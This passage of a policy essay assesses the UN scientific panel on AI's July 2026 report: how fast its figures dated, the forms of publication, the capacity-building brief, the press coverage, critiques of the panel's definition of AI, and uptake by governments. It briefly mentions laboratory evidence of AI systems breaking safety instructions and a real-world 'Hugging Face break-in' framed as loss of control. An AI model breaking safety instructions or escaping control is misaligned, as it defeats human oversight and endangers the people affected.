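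For most findings, *g* should be the age of the evidence, not of the report. To show that AI can do AI research, the panel used results from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which AI agents beat people when both had two hours. METR published RE-Bench in November 2024, about 19 months before the panel's report. If time horizons doubled every 4.6 months over that period, they grew roughly 17-fold. The panel acknowledges that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling".

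Research on jobs has a similar delay. Bengio said such studies take one or two years, while AI keeps improving. Even a panel that published monthly would be reporting on how AI systems from a year or two earlier affected jobs. More frequent reports help most with benchmark scores, which researchers can produce within days of a model's release.

### The July figures in late 2026

By December 2026, several of the figures already looked out of date. The panel's 88% for FrontierMath covers only the easier problems, in Tiers 1 to 3, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest. The GPQA Diamond figure will probably still be roughly right in May 2027, but only because scores had little room left to rise. The chart also leaves out ARC-AGI-3, on which scores rose quickly in the autumn.

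The passages on control went out of date even faster. In July, the panel's clearest evidence that AI systems break safety instructions came from laboratory tests. The Hugging Face break-in followed, and in September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI quoted Bengio as saying that the conditions for losing control had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

The broader finding about pace has held up better, as METR's November results confirm. Findings about trends seem to stay current longer than scores do, which is a good reason for an annual report to concentrate on trends and leave the latest scores to a quicker publication.

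### Speed, review and the form of publication

Every round of review catches some mistakes and makes the figures older. The right balance depends on what the host is publishing.

| Form | Recent example | Review | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report | UN panel, July 2026 | All 40 members must broadly agree | Trends, disagreements between experts, and slow-moving subjects such as jobs |
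| Thematic brief | UN panel, September and November 2026 | Lighter than for the annual report | One event or question that governments are about to discuss |
| Key update | International AI Safety Report, October and November 2025 | Lighter than for the full report | A chapter of the annual report that is ageing quickly |
| Continuously updated database | Epoch AI's databases | Staff check entries and can correct them later | Scores, release dates, computing power and investment |

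Briefs get the lighter scrutiny that Oweke worries about, and they have no scheduled follow-up. The panel can write about loss of control in September and never return to the subject, so briefs are a poor way to keep a series going.

The International AI Safety Report found a useful compromise in 2025 by publishing two short "key updates" between its full editions of January 2025 and February 2026. The first covered capabilities, and the second covered safeguards and risk management. The first update cut the wait for news on capabilities from a year to less than nine months. At the UN panel's doubling times, time horizons would grow by a factor of 2.3 to 4.4 over the shorter wait, compared with 3.3 to 8 over a full year.

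A database stays much more current. Even if it were updated only once a month, time horizons would grow by less than 20% between updates. Staff can also correct an error on the day they find it, while the wrong year in the panel's executive summary will stay in every copy officials have already downloaded. But a minister won't learn from a database why a score of 88% may overstate what a model can do. The numbers can also change after someone has cited them, so the host should keep dated copies of every version online.

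The panel could combine two of these forms in its next annual report. The members could settle the text in March 2027 and have the secretariat add a table of current scores in the week before publication. They would need to agree beforehand on which tests and setups to include, but not on the results. This wouldn't require a new mandate, because the scores would come from existing research.

### The November brief on capacity-building

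The panel's second thematic brief, on what countries need to benefit from AI, came out just before a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's main finding that a country can use existing AI systems, adapt openly available models or build its own. The best choice depends on the problem, the country's resources and its priorities.

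The panel thinks data receives the least investment, although it is what countries can reuse most. It also finds that a country can adapt a language model at modest cost by using an open model, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. The UN Innovation Network adds in the brief that counts of computing power, models and training courses "tell only part of the story". Countries also need expertise, working institutions and the ability to evaluate AI systems.

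This is useful advice for most of the UN's members, which will never build a frontier model, but it also shows how the panel is spending its time. In July the panel promised to update its report progressively through the year. Neither of its first two briefs was about how fast AI is advancing; one dealt with control of AI agents and the other with capacity. The panel's list of possible future briefs doesn't include the pace of progress either, but the list isn't binding, since neither of the first two briefs was on it.

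Capacity and progress are harder to separate than this division suggests. A ministry choosing between an open model and a subscription to a frontier one needs to know how far behind the open model is, and that gap can change within months. Xinhua also reports the panel's view that countries taking the cheaper routes can "sidestep many AI risks". This is probably true of risks from their own AI systems, but taking those routes won't protect them from other people's. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, made this point two days before the brief's release. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), he said that low-income countries have six incident response teams between them, compared with 500 in high-income countries.

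### How people received the July report

Much of the press coverage was about danger and inequality. Euronews' *Window to control AI is narrowing as UN warns of growing inequality* (2026) put both in its headline. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio's warning that science can't guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

News coverage left out some of the panel's qualifications. The panel wrote, citing one study, that the length of "certain software tasks" that AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, applied this figure to the "task complexity" of AI in general. A reader could easily conclude that AI doctors and robots were improving at the same rate. The panel could make this mistake less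 likely by putting the qualification in the same short sentence as the number and giving an example of a task the figure doesn't cover.

Reporters at the launch were frustrated that the panel made no recommendations. One from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should examine new models before release. Another, from AFP, pointed out that the IPCC had described climate science for decades without prompting enough action. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work, and that facts get distorted when people mix them with preferences. He added that scientists can still argue for policies elsewhere, as he and Ressa do.

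The distinction is sensible but hard to maintain. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the panel "calls for stronger independent evaluation, international cooperation, and common standards". The panel had invited this reading by writing, for example, that AI agents are a change that "demands action".

The most detailed objection to the wording is about the panel's definition of AI. *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares this definition with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD described AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with varying autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU restored the second in its AI Act. The panel's definition uses neither phrase. It describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", and doesn't mention objectives or the people who set them. Salvaggio argues that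 policies based on this definition will overlook those people's responsibility.

Salvaggio has a point about the definition, which a government should not copy into a law on liability. He is less convincing about the report as a whole. He quotes a passage that attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, and the panel also writes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data and safeguards. At the launch, Bengio said AI "is developed by humans under societal rules and incentives".

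For tracking AI progress, the more important part of the panel's definition is its statement that learning from experience unifies current AI. Taken literally, this would exclude the rule-based planning and logic software that the OECD's experts considered the leading AI for problem solving in 2024. Two bodies with different definitions could agree on every test result and still disagree about which AI system is best in a field.

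Other critics have focused on the panel's independence, including Tucker and colleagues, and Ahmed, who investigated its donors. No one seems to have published a detailed scientific challenge to the figures on progress. That may be because the figures are sound, or because anyone who doubts them would raise their doubts with Epoch AI or METR.

### Whether governments have used the findings

The panel wrote the report for the Global Dialogue in Geneva, which opened five days after publication, so delegations had very little time to study it. The report did influence how the UN presented the meeting. A UN preview, Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), took the quoted phrase in its headline from Bengio's warning at the launch.

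Governments have paid much more attention to AI since then. According to Gill, 135 leaders raised concerns about it at the General Assembly's high-level week in September, up from three in 2017. By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland to control frontier models. The panel had timed its September brief for the high-level week, but leaders had been reading about the Hugging Face break-in for two months, so they might well have raised the same concerns without the panel.

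The Bridgetown summit on 23 November is slightly better evidence. Panel members were expected to attend, along with ministers, company executives and heads of AI safety institutes. The summit's final call was for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed shared regional pools of computing power. These proposals fit well with the panel's November brief, but developing countries had been asking for such help long before the panel existed.

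The clearest user of the findings so far is the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, rather than any government. At Bridgetown he said countries needed a shared understanding of emerging risks, independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems and more openness about incidents, all of which the panel had discussed. There is little public evidence that any government has changed a law, a budget or a testing programme because of the July report, but five months is a short time for such changes. Before the May Dialogue, the panel could ask governments which findings they have used.

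Guterres wants member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica (2026) notes that he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade them. Gill has said that countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation. If talks begin this winter, the panel's most recent general account of AI progress will be the July report, with figures from May 2026. An update of a few pages on capabilities, like the Safety Report's, would give the negotiators more current information.
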